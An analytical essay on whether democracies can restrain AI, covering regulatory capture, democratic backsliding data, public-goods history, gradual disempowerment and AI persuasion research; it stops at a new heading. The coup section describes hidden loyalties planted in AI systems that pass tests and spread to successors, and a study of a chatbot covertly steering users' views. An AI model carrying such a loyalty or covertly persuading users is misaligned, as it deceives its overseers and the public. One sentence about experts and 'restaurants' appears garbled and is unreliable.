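Companies often know more about their products than the officials who regulate them. Robert Kehoe's industry-funded research on leaded petrol shows how much this can matter. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that AI makes the problem worse. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who says that large technology companies can move easily across borders while small, underfunded agencies each enforce one part of the law. Trade secrets also protect the companies from public scrutiny. This is plausible, but Veitch does not measure how often companies escape regulation this way.

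A company can also threaten to invest elsewhere, and it may not have to say so. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary's leaders avoided the subject because the city depended on a single employer, U.S. Steel, and they feared how it might react. Evidence that such fears shape policy more widely is mixed. Elkjær and Iversen found little sign that global capital increasingly constrains what democratic governments spend on redistribution.

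Gary also illustrates control over the agenda, the set of questions that come up for a decision. This may be the most important channel, and it is the hardest to measure. Pollsters mostly ask about ideas that politicians are already discussing, so a proposal that powerful people have kept out of politics would not appear in Gilens's data. One reader of Gelman's post suggested that no policy gets onto the agenda without support from some part of the richest 1%, who then disagree among themselves. That would explain why the affluent seem to lose so often. But an idea can also be missing from the agenda because few people want it, and telling the difference takes detailed case studies like Crenson's.

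### Why blocking is easier than passing

Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a person or body whose agreement a law needs. In the United States, a bill usually has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and a court may later strike it down.

If a bill needs the approval of four bodies, each with an independent 80% chance of approving it, the bill has a 41% chance of passing. A supporter who makes one body certain to approve raises the bill's chance to 51%. An opponent who cuts one body's chance of approving from 80% to 20% lowers the bill's chance to 10%. Because the bill needs all four approvals, the opponent can also choose whichever body is easiest to influence.

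Gilens's data show how hard it is to change policy. When most poor, middle-income and affluent people all wanted a policy, it passed only 40% of the time, compared with 24% when most people in all three groups opposed it. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) says that the rich have an important ability to veto change, and some of the figures fit that claim. When the poor and the middle wanted a policy but the affluent did not, it passed 20% of the time, no more often than when all three groups opposed it, but the 20% figure rests on only 54 cases.

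Veto points help whoever gains from inaction, and that is not always the rich. In the disagreements that Branham and colleagues studied, middle earners more often wanted to keep things as they were, and 67 of the middle earners' 87 wins were changes that did not happen. American senators from slave states, and later from segregated ones, used the Senate's rules to block laws for generations, and today the same rules can protect a popular health programme from repeal.

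When legislatures do not act on a new technology, the companies developing it usually benefit. A company can generally train a more powerful AI model unless a law forbids it, so those who profit from this only have to stop such laws from passing. By contrast, a company needs permission before it can sell a new medicine, so inaction works against it. If a legislature required licences for frontier AI, the veto points that make such a law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal.

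Until then, delay may do more harm than it does in most areas of policy. Supporters of a failed pensions bill can bring it back in a few years and face much the same problem, but after an AI bill fails, companies go on building more capable models.

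## Is democracy weakening, and do weaker democracies cope worse with danger?

Most research on whether governments follow public opinion assumes that elections, courts and newspapers work. Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of these institutions, usually by an elected government. It increases catastrophic AI risk only if it is actually happening and people in less democratic countries are less well protected from danger.

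### How much the ratings have fallen

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to score features of each country's politics, such as how much the government censors the media. Usually five or more experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. One of these, the Liberal Democracy Index, covers elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government.

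Freedom House, an American non-profit, has analysts answer 25 questions about each country's political rights and civil liberties. Each answer is worth up to 4 points, so the maximum score is 100. Staff and outside advisers challenge the proposed scores at review meetings. Freedom House (2026) acknowledges that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares the two ratings for the United States with a third, from the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU):

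| | V-Dem (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) | EIU (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.80 | 93 | 8.22 |
| 2015 | 0.85 | 90 | 8.05 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |

All three scores fell in 2025, V-Dem's by 18% of the full scale, Freedom House's by 3% and the EIU's by 2%. Part of the difference is probably due to how the scores are built. Freedom House spreads its points evenly over 25 questions, so even a serious loss in one area, such as Congress's oversight of the president, lowers the score by only a few points. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index gives more weight to checks on the executive, where most of the American decline took place.

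V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 estimate. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year drop. The experts did not score American elections again in 2025 because there was no national election that year, so the index still relies on the 2024 elections and does not cover the midterms of November 2026.

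The worldwide evidence is less clear. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries that are becoming less democratic and 18 that are becoming more so, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. They conclude that democracy for the average person in the world is back to its 1978 level. But four of V-Dem's five principal investigators argue in a commentary in the same report that some of its conclusions are overstated.

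The measured decline in democracy is larger when countries are weighted by population. The average score has then fallen 30% from its 2003 peak, compared with 10% from its 2012 peak when every country counts equally. Between 2024 and 2025, the unweighted average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

Estimates of how many people live in democratic or free countries depend heavily on how India is classified, because it has roughly 18% of the world's population. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, but they count India as an autocracy. If they counted it as a democracy, the figure would be about 56%. The share of people living in countries that Freedom House rates as Free has fallen from 46% to 21% in two decades, mostly because Freedom House downgraded India to Partly Free in 2021.

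Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. But of the 87 countries Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free ever since, including the United States.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng ask whether the decline partly reflects changes in how experts judge democracies. They looked at facts that take little judgement to record and found hardly any sign of a global decline in the decade or so before 2021. Governing parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who reached their term limits seriously tried to stay in office in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were imprisoned for their work, but fewer were murdered.

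Their explanation is that years of alarming news may have made experts stricter. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some experts being harsher than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If one expert gives a country 3 points out of 4 and a harsher one gives it 2, the model can adjust for the difference. But if both experts become half a point stricter over ten years, the model will treat the change as a decline in the country's democracy.

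Critics replied that elections are only part of democracy, and that governments can weaken courts or frighten newspapers while still allowing the opposition to win. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used a more sophisticated method to build democracy scores from observable facts. Little and Meng write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that the resulting trend was almost identical to their own. Weitzel and colleagues took the trend as evidence of backsliding, although the changes were tiny and well within the margin of error.

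*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that political scientists who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than others in the same survey. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison would not reveal a bias that both groups shared.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those who answered the global question first gave their own country 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering the global question first did, however, make experts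 significantly more pessimistic about their country's restaurants.

The experiment counts against a strong version of the bias claim, but most of the researchers who ran it work on V-Dem, and answering one survey question does little to reproduce the effect of reading bad news for ten years. Little and Meng also ask a good question that their critics have not fully answered: if leaders around the world are weakening people's rights, why aren't they staying in power longer?

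The argument is mostly about global averages, though, and Little and Meng accept that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have become less democratic. Their data also end before the American decline of 2025. Much of that decline consists of publicly recorded actions, although experts can disagree about how much harm they did. Nord and colleagues note that President Trump signed 225 executive orders that year while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor, and that he dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. The evidence for a large decline is therefore much better for the United States than for the world as a whole. The American case may also matter more for AI policy, since so many frontier AI companies are based there.

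### Votes, drains and children's lives

Women's suffrage in the United States offers a test of whether political equality protects people. Women gained the vote at different times in different states before a constitutional amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) uses these differences to study how governments responded. Legislators changed how they voted almost at once, and local spending on public health rose sharply. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene. Child deaths fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 a year nationwide.

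This is good evidence because the changes followed each state's own suffrage law, and something that affected the whole country at once, such as new medical knowledge, cannot explain that timing. The knowledge still mattered, because scientists had recently worked out how bacteria spread disease, so the new voters could demand a remedy that worked. Similarly, Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues found that when the first antibacterial drugs reached the United States in 1937, deaths of mothers fell further in the states that had given women the vote early.

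In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggest that a wider vote might lead to more spending on things that benefit everyone. Politicians can win votes either by doing favours for particular people or by providing public goods, and favours become more expensive as the number of voters grows. Lizzeri and Persico apply this argument to nineteenth-century Britain, where growing towns badly needed water and sewers.

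Suppose a town of 1,000 people has £1,000, which it could spend on drains worth £3 to each person. If only 100 people can vote, a politician needs 51 votes and can offer each of those voters a favour worth nearly £20, so they prefer the favour to the drains. If all 1,000 can vote, the politician needs 501 votes and can offer only about £2 each, so voters prefer the drains. Some of the original 100 voters may also prefer the wider vote, because 49 of them get nothing when politicians compete with favours.

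Lizzeri and Persico point out that British towns spent more on public health after the voting reforms of the 1830s. But the towns were also growing, and cholera had arrived, so the timing is weaker evidence than Miller's comparison of American states.

The economist Jonathan Chapman studied nineteenth-century British town councils in *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (2018). He found that spending on public goods rose as the vote spread beyond the richest residents, then fell as it reached poorer ones. A higher local tax was an immediate hardship for poorer households, while the benefits of a new sewer were years away, so they could vote against works that would have protected their own families.

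Together these studies suggest that extending the vote helps when the new voters want protection and can afford it. A law that made AI safer but raised prices or cost jobs might face the same opposition, unless somebody compensated the people who could least afford it.

### Why Sen thought democracies prevent famine

The economist Amartya Sen famously claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. His explanation closely fits the argument about exposure. Famines almost never kill rulers, so a ruler who doesn't need votes can ignore one. Elected politicians are exposed to the danger because they may lose office if voters starve. The government also learns from a free press where people are going hungry, which lower-level officials may prefer to hide.

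Sen contrasted India with China. Since independence in 1947, India has had no famine on the scale of those under British rule, while China's famine of 1958–61 killed around 30 million people. Local Chinese officials had reported imaginary harvests, and the government kept taking grain from districts that had none to spare.

Some cases appear to contradict the claim that functioning democracies do not have famines. Bangladesh had an elected government during its famine of 1974, as did Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when many people died of hunger. Defenders of the claim can reply that these democracies did not function well, or that the later two crises were too small to count as famines. Some of these replies are reasonable, but if every democracy that has a famine is judged not to be a functioning one, the claim is true by definition. It is safer to say that large famines have been much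 rarer under elected governments with a free press.

Sen also argued that democracy does much less about hunger that kills slowly. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than the entire Chinese famine caused. Newspapers and opposition parties can easily embarrass a government over a sudden disaster with visible victims, but less easily over underweight children who die a few at a time. Pressing a government to prevent a catastrophe would be harder still if there were no victims to show until it was too late.

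### Voters reward relief, not preparation

Famine relief comes after the danger has appeared. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether American voters also reward politicians for preparing. It compares presidential election results in US counties with federal disaster spending between 1988 and 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation.

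Yet they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. On that estimate, a president who moved $100 million from relief to preparation would save the country $1.5 billion but lose votes. The ratio is uncertain, and a 2005 study for the US government's disaster agency put the benefit at about $4 per dollar. Even $4 is a very good return, but voters do not appear to reward preparation.

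Voters don't have to be stupid to reward disaster relief more than prevention. They know what the government has done when they receive a relief cheque, but they may never learn that a new drain saved their house from flooding. They also can't easily tell useful preparation from waste, as the argument over the year-2000 computer bug showed, and they may not see the benefits of preparation before the next election.

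This is a serious problem for the hope that voters will make governments act on AI in advance, since rules on testing are a form of preparation. But the study covers only one democracy, so it gives no reason to think that autocrats prepare better. They can spend on preparation without risking defeat at an election, but voters are also less able to punish them for neglecting it.

### Counting the dead in the pandemic

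Reported COVID-19 deaths are an unreliable way to compare democracies with autocracies, because governments differed in how many people they tested, which deaths they attributed to the virus, and how honest they were about the totals. At first, autocracy seemed to have done better. China locked down whole cities and reported very few deaths, while the United States and much of Europe reported hundreds of thousands. Excess deaths are a better measure. They are the number of people who died from any cause minus the number expected to die in normal times.

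In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that there had been 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, almost three times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported. Russia's excess deaths were about three and a half times its reported toll. India's were nearly ten times its reported toll, although the Indian government rejected that estimate, so undercounting was not limited to closed dictatorships. These are approximate rates for five countries, based on the WHO's figures:

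| | Political system | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Democracy | 870 |
| Russia | Autocracy | 730 |
| United States | Democracy | 280 |
| China | Autocracy | About zero |
| New Zealand | Democracy | Below zero |

Death rates varied widely within each group. New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal, partly because its lockdowns and closed borders also kept out flu, while Peru had one of the highest death rates in the world. A country's political system did not determine how many of its people died.

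China's success also looks less impressive if we count the deaths that followed the end of its restrictions. China lifted the restrictions suddenly in December 2022, when many of its oldest people had not had enough vaccine doses. A 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months, while the government had reported about 60,000 hospital deaths for roughly the first five weeks. The study's estimate amounts to about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, less than half the American rate for the first two years of the pandemic. Even if the data are badly wrong, China probably lost a smaller share of its people than the United States did.

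However, the Chinese government's secrecy did harm elsewhere. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about the new disease. Warnings are most valuable at that early stage, but officials who fear their superiors have a reason to suppress them.

Comparisons of many countries are slightly more favourable to democracy. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jain, Clarke and Beaney, 2022) found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries. But democracies also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, and countries that do not publish reliable death records are hard to include. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* the same year found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and each other. Trust may therefore have mattered more than the form of government, and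 not every democracy has it. In Pew's March 2026 survey, 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working.

### Do eroding democracies lose the capacity to act?

The pandemic comparisons are between democracies and autocracies, so they do not show what happens to a democracy as it weakens. A weakening democracy may lose the strengths of democracy without gaining those of autocracy. It might, for example, lose the skilled officials it would need to inspect an AI company.

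Nord and colleagues report that public administration has become less impartial in 21 of the 44 countries that are becoming less democratic, and more impartial in 12 of the 18 that are becoming more democratic. The two seem to move together, but this doesn't show that democratic decline makes administration less impartial, since a war or an economic crisis could weaken both. And officials can become less impartial without becoming less able to handle a disaster. Nord and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than 300,000 employees left the US federal government in 2025. The effect on the government's ability to handle a crisis depends on who left and what work they did.

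Better evidence comes from *A Costly Commitment* (Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, 2024), which compared Italian towns where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. Close results are partly luck, so the towns should otherwise have been similar. Under populist mayors, senior officials were forced out more often, the share of highly educated officials fell, and more public contracts ran over budget. But a populist mayor may leave elections, courts and newspapers alone, so this evidence supports the claim about erosion only indirectly.

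The evidence that democratic erosion makes countries less cooperative abroad is weaker. The United States cut its funding and political support for international organisations in 2025 (HeraldNet, *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world*), the same year its democracy ratings fell. But this is one country under one president, who might have made the same cuts even if Congress had not weakened. *Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) studied about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945 and found that foreign policy disagreements between a country and the other members mattered more than nationalism. It did not test the effect of democratic erosion.

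Autocracies can make agreements when it suits them, as the Soviet Union did with the test ban treaty of 1963. Inspections were the main obstacle then, and they might be again, since a treaty on AI might require inspections of data centres. Governments that hide their weaknesses from their own citizens are unlikely to want foreign inspectors looking for them.

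## How could AI itself weaken the public's power to act?

Governments have so far weakened courts and newspapers mostly without AI. But advanced AI could take away some of the ways ordinary people can influence their rulers. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and voters who agree on what went wrong can remove a government. If AI weakens these powers, societies will become less able to restrain it as it becomes more capable, and waiting to act will be riskier than it looks.

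### When a state stops needing its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. People also influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but much of their influence comes from being needed. This is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on its people. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to paying for labour, and a state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. In this account, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped lead states to fund schools and extend political rights.

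AI could end that dependence in four steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more jobs. Companies that keep their human workers lose business to companies that replace them.
2. Income goes to the owners of AI instead of to workers, who have less to spend and can no longer threaten to strike.
3. The state collects most of its taxes from AI companies, so it depends on their profits and much less on a healthy, educated and cooperative population.
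4. Ignoring citizens costs the state less, while the companies use their wealth to shape its laws.

Nobody has to plan this, and every AI system involved could be doing exactly what its owner wants.

Suppose a government collects 1,000 a year in taxes, 800 of it from workers, and protesters demand reforms that would cost 100. If the government represses the protesters, strikes and emigration will cut what it collects from workers by 30%, or 240, so reform is cheaper. Now suppose AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers pay only 200. The same repression would cost the government only 60, so it would save money by refusing the reforms, even though the protesters are as numerous and angry as before.

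The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues built a general theory on similar reasoning in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Rulers have to satisfy the people whose support they need, and when those people are few, private favours cost less than public goods, as in Lizzeri and Persico's account of the vote in Britain. An AI that let a ruler stay in power with fewer supporters should therefore lead to fewer public goods. Preventing human extinction may be an exception, since the ruler and their supporters would also die.

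Sharing the profits of AI would keep people fed, but it would not restore their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them. People might also notice this change too late. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything, so people could get richer while losing their bargaining power.

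### Oil states, pensioners and slow adoption

States that live on oil are the closest real comparison to a state that doesn't need its workers. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income comes from something like rent instead of taxes on a productive population. Many are autocracies that keep taxes low and buy loyalty with public money, but oil may not be the reason they are autocracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still needs its workers, so it is only a partial test of what happens when a state doesn't.

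Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most no longer work or fight, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. This suggests that a vote can protect people with little economic leverage, at least while the rest of society still has some. The argument about lost leverage is therefore stronger as a warning about what could happen to elections over time than as a prediction that governments will abandon their citizens as soon as machines can replace them.

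The replacement could also be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take much longer to adopt a technology than inventors take to improve it. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Slow adoption would give legislatures time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends mainly on how far replacement goes rather than how fast. An AI company also faces fewer obstacles to automating its own work than a hospital or a court does.

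Forecasts are little help with the timing. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which AI researchers saw a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When asked about all human occupations instead, they put the date for a 50% chance at 2116.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Someone could also seize power suddenly. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

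A leader with an automated army would not have to persuade military officers to join a coup. If a plot needs ten human commanders and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only 35%. In practice officers watch each other, so a coup is closer to an assurance game, in which each joins if the others seem likely to.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could commission military AI that obeys its commander even when the orders are illegal. A developer could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems, which would behave normally in tests and pass the loyalty on to the next systems they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack. 80,000 Hours adds that a coup might not need a large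 force, because a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

Automated officials would remove a quieter check. A tax inspector who thinks an order is illegal can delay it, leak it or resign.

AI soldiers could in principle be safer than human ones, who have carried out many coups and massacres. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and an army could require several people to approve important commands. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against its owner. These safeguards depend on outsiders being able to check how a system was trained, and on nobody being able to retrain it later. Researchers can't yet be sure of finding a well-hidden loyalty in an AI system, and until they can, it would be rash to replace people who can refuse orders.

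### Who would resist?

Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from an extreme concentration of power, which is one of the best reasons for hope. By Olson's reasoning, this group should do better than most at protecting itself, because presidents, generals, billionaires and rival companies each have enough at stake to justify providing some of the defence alone. They would also have nowhere to move to if one ruler controlled everything.

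People can stop a takeover only if they notice it in time, and those who would resist a rival's takeover might welcome their own. 80,000 Hours warns that publicizing the danger could lead each side to grab power for fear that another will. Safeguards can also add to the danger, since stronger government control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

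Concentration of power would reduce some other risks. A single developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people would be able to use AI to make a biological weapon. If one country held all the power, a war between great powers would be impossible. These are serious advantages, but a race to become the only developer could be more dangerous than the competition it would end. 80,000 Hours considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear.

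Rivals can check each other only if they have comparable AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China 15%. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's total, but it suggests that control of computing power is far more concentrated than control of the economy. No company yet earns even 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, so nobody is close to the economic dominance described in the most extreme scenarios.

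Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability more widely. A country that distrusts foreign AI companies can adapt one to its own laws and values. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that open models are enough, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because profiting from an open model still takes capital. A company with a giant data centre can run far more copies of the same model than a small charity can.

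### Seven ways to jam a government

People who still have votes and leverage also need to work out what they want and get institutions to respond. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, picture government as a loop. Citizens supply input through votes, petitions, lawsuits and protests. Officials, courts and legislatures process it into decisions. Feedback then tells citizens what the government decided and why, so that they can object or vote differently next time. The draft lists seven ways in which AI could break the loop, along with various remedies:

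| Threat | How AI could cause it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on fewer ideas | Demand for original ideas, especially in research, may push companies to build more varied models |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and flatter their users harden the users' views | Developers can train assistants to disagree |
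| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, well-written submissions swamp officials | Agencies can consult randomly selected citizens |
| Epistemic flood | False or doubtful content costs far less to make than to check | Officials can publish quick corrections that people want to share |
| Unauditable authority | AI makes too many decisions for anyone to review, for reasons nobody can verify | Agencies can keep detailed records of each decision |
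| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models whose developers have already chosen their values | Governments can use several suppliers or adapt open models |
| Power concentration | People lose leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers at the same time | Governments can limit what AI does without human approval |

AI can do damage by congesting the bureaucracy, even if nobody lies. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments a month and receives 800. A lobby group then uses AI to send 9,200 more, all polite and factually correct. If the agency picks 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, it will read only about 80 of the original 800. Other groups then have a reason to send thousands as well, and everyone's comments count for less. The agency could let AI choose what to read, but any bias in that AI would affect whose comments officials read.

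The evidence for several of these threats comes from cases in which AI did little or nothing. After the 2020 election, activists without advanced AI sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many public records requests that it had to divert staff from running elections. In January 2024, robocalls with a fake version of Joe Biden's voice urged an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire to skip the primary. Biden still won as a write-in candidate. These cases show that institutions are vulnerable, but not how much worse AI will make things. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to simulate how much AI-written input a comment system can take before it fails.

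### Can AI talk people round?

Researchers have tested persuasion much more thoroughly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain chat by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to change their mind about a policy. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. This is how far each group moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

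| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

AI seems to have persuaded people more than human debaters did mainly because it wrote more. It typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims shifted opinions further, but the truth of the claims made little difference, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether tailoring arguments to the individual adds much.

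AI also did better than professional fundraisers when people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a fundraiser increased it by about 7p. However, the fundraisers had to communicate by text, while canvassers usually talk to people in person.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect, compared with an unrelated chat, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

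These participants had agreed to a long conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to the fear that a company could secretly steer its users. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure showed a very small effect. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

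Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people using the secretly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention a basic income. But people whose usual conversations gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up were no more persuaded than the rest, so a few sentences added to a chat about something else may not persuade people much. Users also became slightly more suspicious of the chatbot and less willing to recommend it.

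The gap between 1 point and 21 is somewhat misleading because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. Velez and colleagues also kept their chatbot restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive or push harder. But their study used an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. Outsiders could also catch a company doing this if they regularly asked its chatbot the same questions.

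The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that a chatbot could quietly sway a whole electorate. It is more worrying when people are willing to follow a long argument, such as when a legislator's aide asks an AI about a bill. If persuasion becomes cheap for everyone, a small campaign group could afford arguments as good as an industry's. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if only a few organizations control the most persuasive models, power could go to whoever can pay for them, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

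### AI that helps people agree

AI's skill with words could also make collective action easier. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model as a mediator for small groups in Britain, with more than 5,000 participants in total. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a divisive question. The model drafted several statements for the group and picked the one it predicted members would rank highest. Members then criticised that statement, and the model revised it.

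Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the exercise. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. But an AI mediator can work with thousands of groups at once, which no human professional can. The experiment does not show that people would stand by a compromise that made them lose money or office.

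Taiwan has tried something similar on a real law. In 2024, when fake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. AI combined their proposals the same day. The citizens agreed on measures such as making platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, and a law passed with support from several parties. Impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. That fall was mostly due to the law and its enforcement, but the assembly shows that AI can help a large group agree quickly enough to be useful to legislators.

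AI could also help people who find official language difficult. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Serge Sharoff on how public debate favours those who already know the right vocabulary, and how AI could help others turn their experience into clear arguments. This may make congestion worse, since officials often treat a well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares about the issue. Whoever runs such a tool can also slant the wording, so the public would need a way to check it.

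### Bargaining over data

AI companies still need things that people write, record and discover, which gives those people some leverage. A single journalist who refuses to let a company train on their articles makes almost no difference to the model, but if most journalists refused together, the company might have to negotiate. Vincent and colleagues therefore propose organisations that would bargain on behalf of large groups of writers, researchers and ordinary users. These organisations could demand payment, limits on how companies use the resulting AI, or reports on what it does.

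Joint bargaining over data has the usual free-rider problem, and each member of the group also has a reason to sell their own data while the others hold out. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023, but they already had a union that could stop its members from working. Freelance writers and social media users have no comparable union. In the United States, independent sellers who agree on terms may also break antitrust law, which exists to prevent cartels. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly which kinds of joint bargaining are legal.

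Companies can also take much of the data they want without asking, because copying it costs almost nothing. They already hold enormous amounts, and they may learn to train models with less new human work. The people who produce data would then lose bargaining power, much as workers do in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, so writers and researchers probably have more to gain by organising now than by waiting.

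## Have democracies been able to restrain AI so far?

Ordinary people still have most of the leverage that AI might one day take away, and since 2024 some of them have tried to use that leverage to get AI rules passed. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where many frontier AI companies are based. It includes the November 2026 midterm elections, the first national elections in which AI was a prominent issue.

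### How much do voters care?

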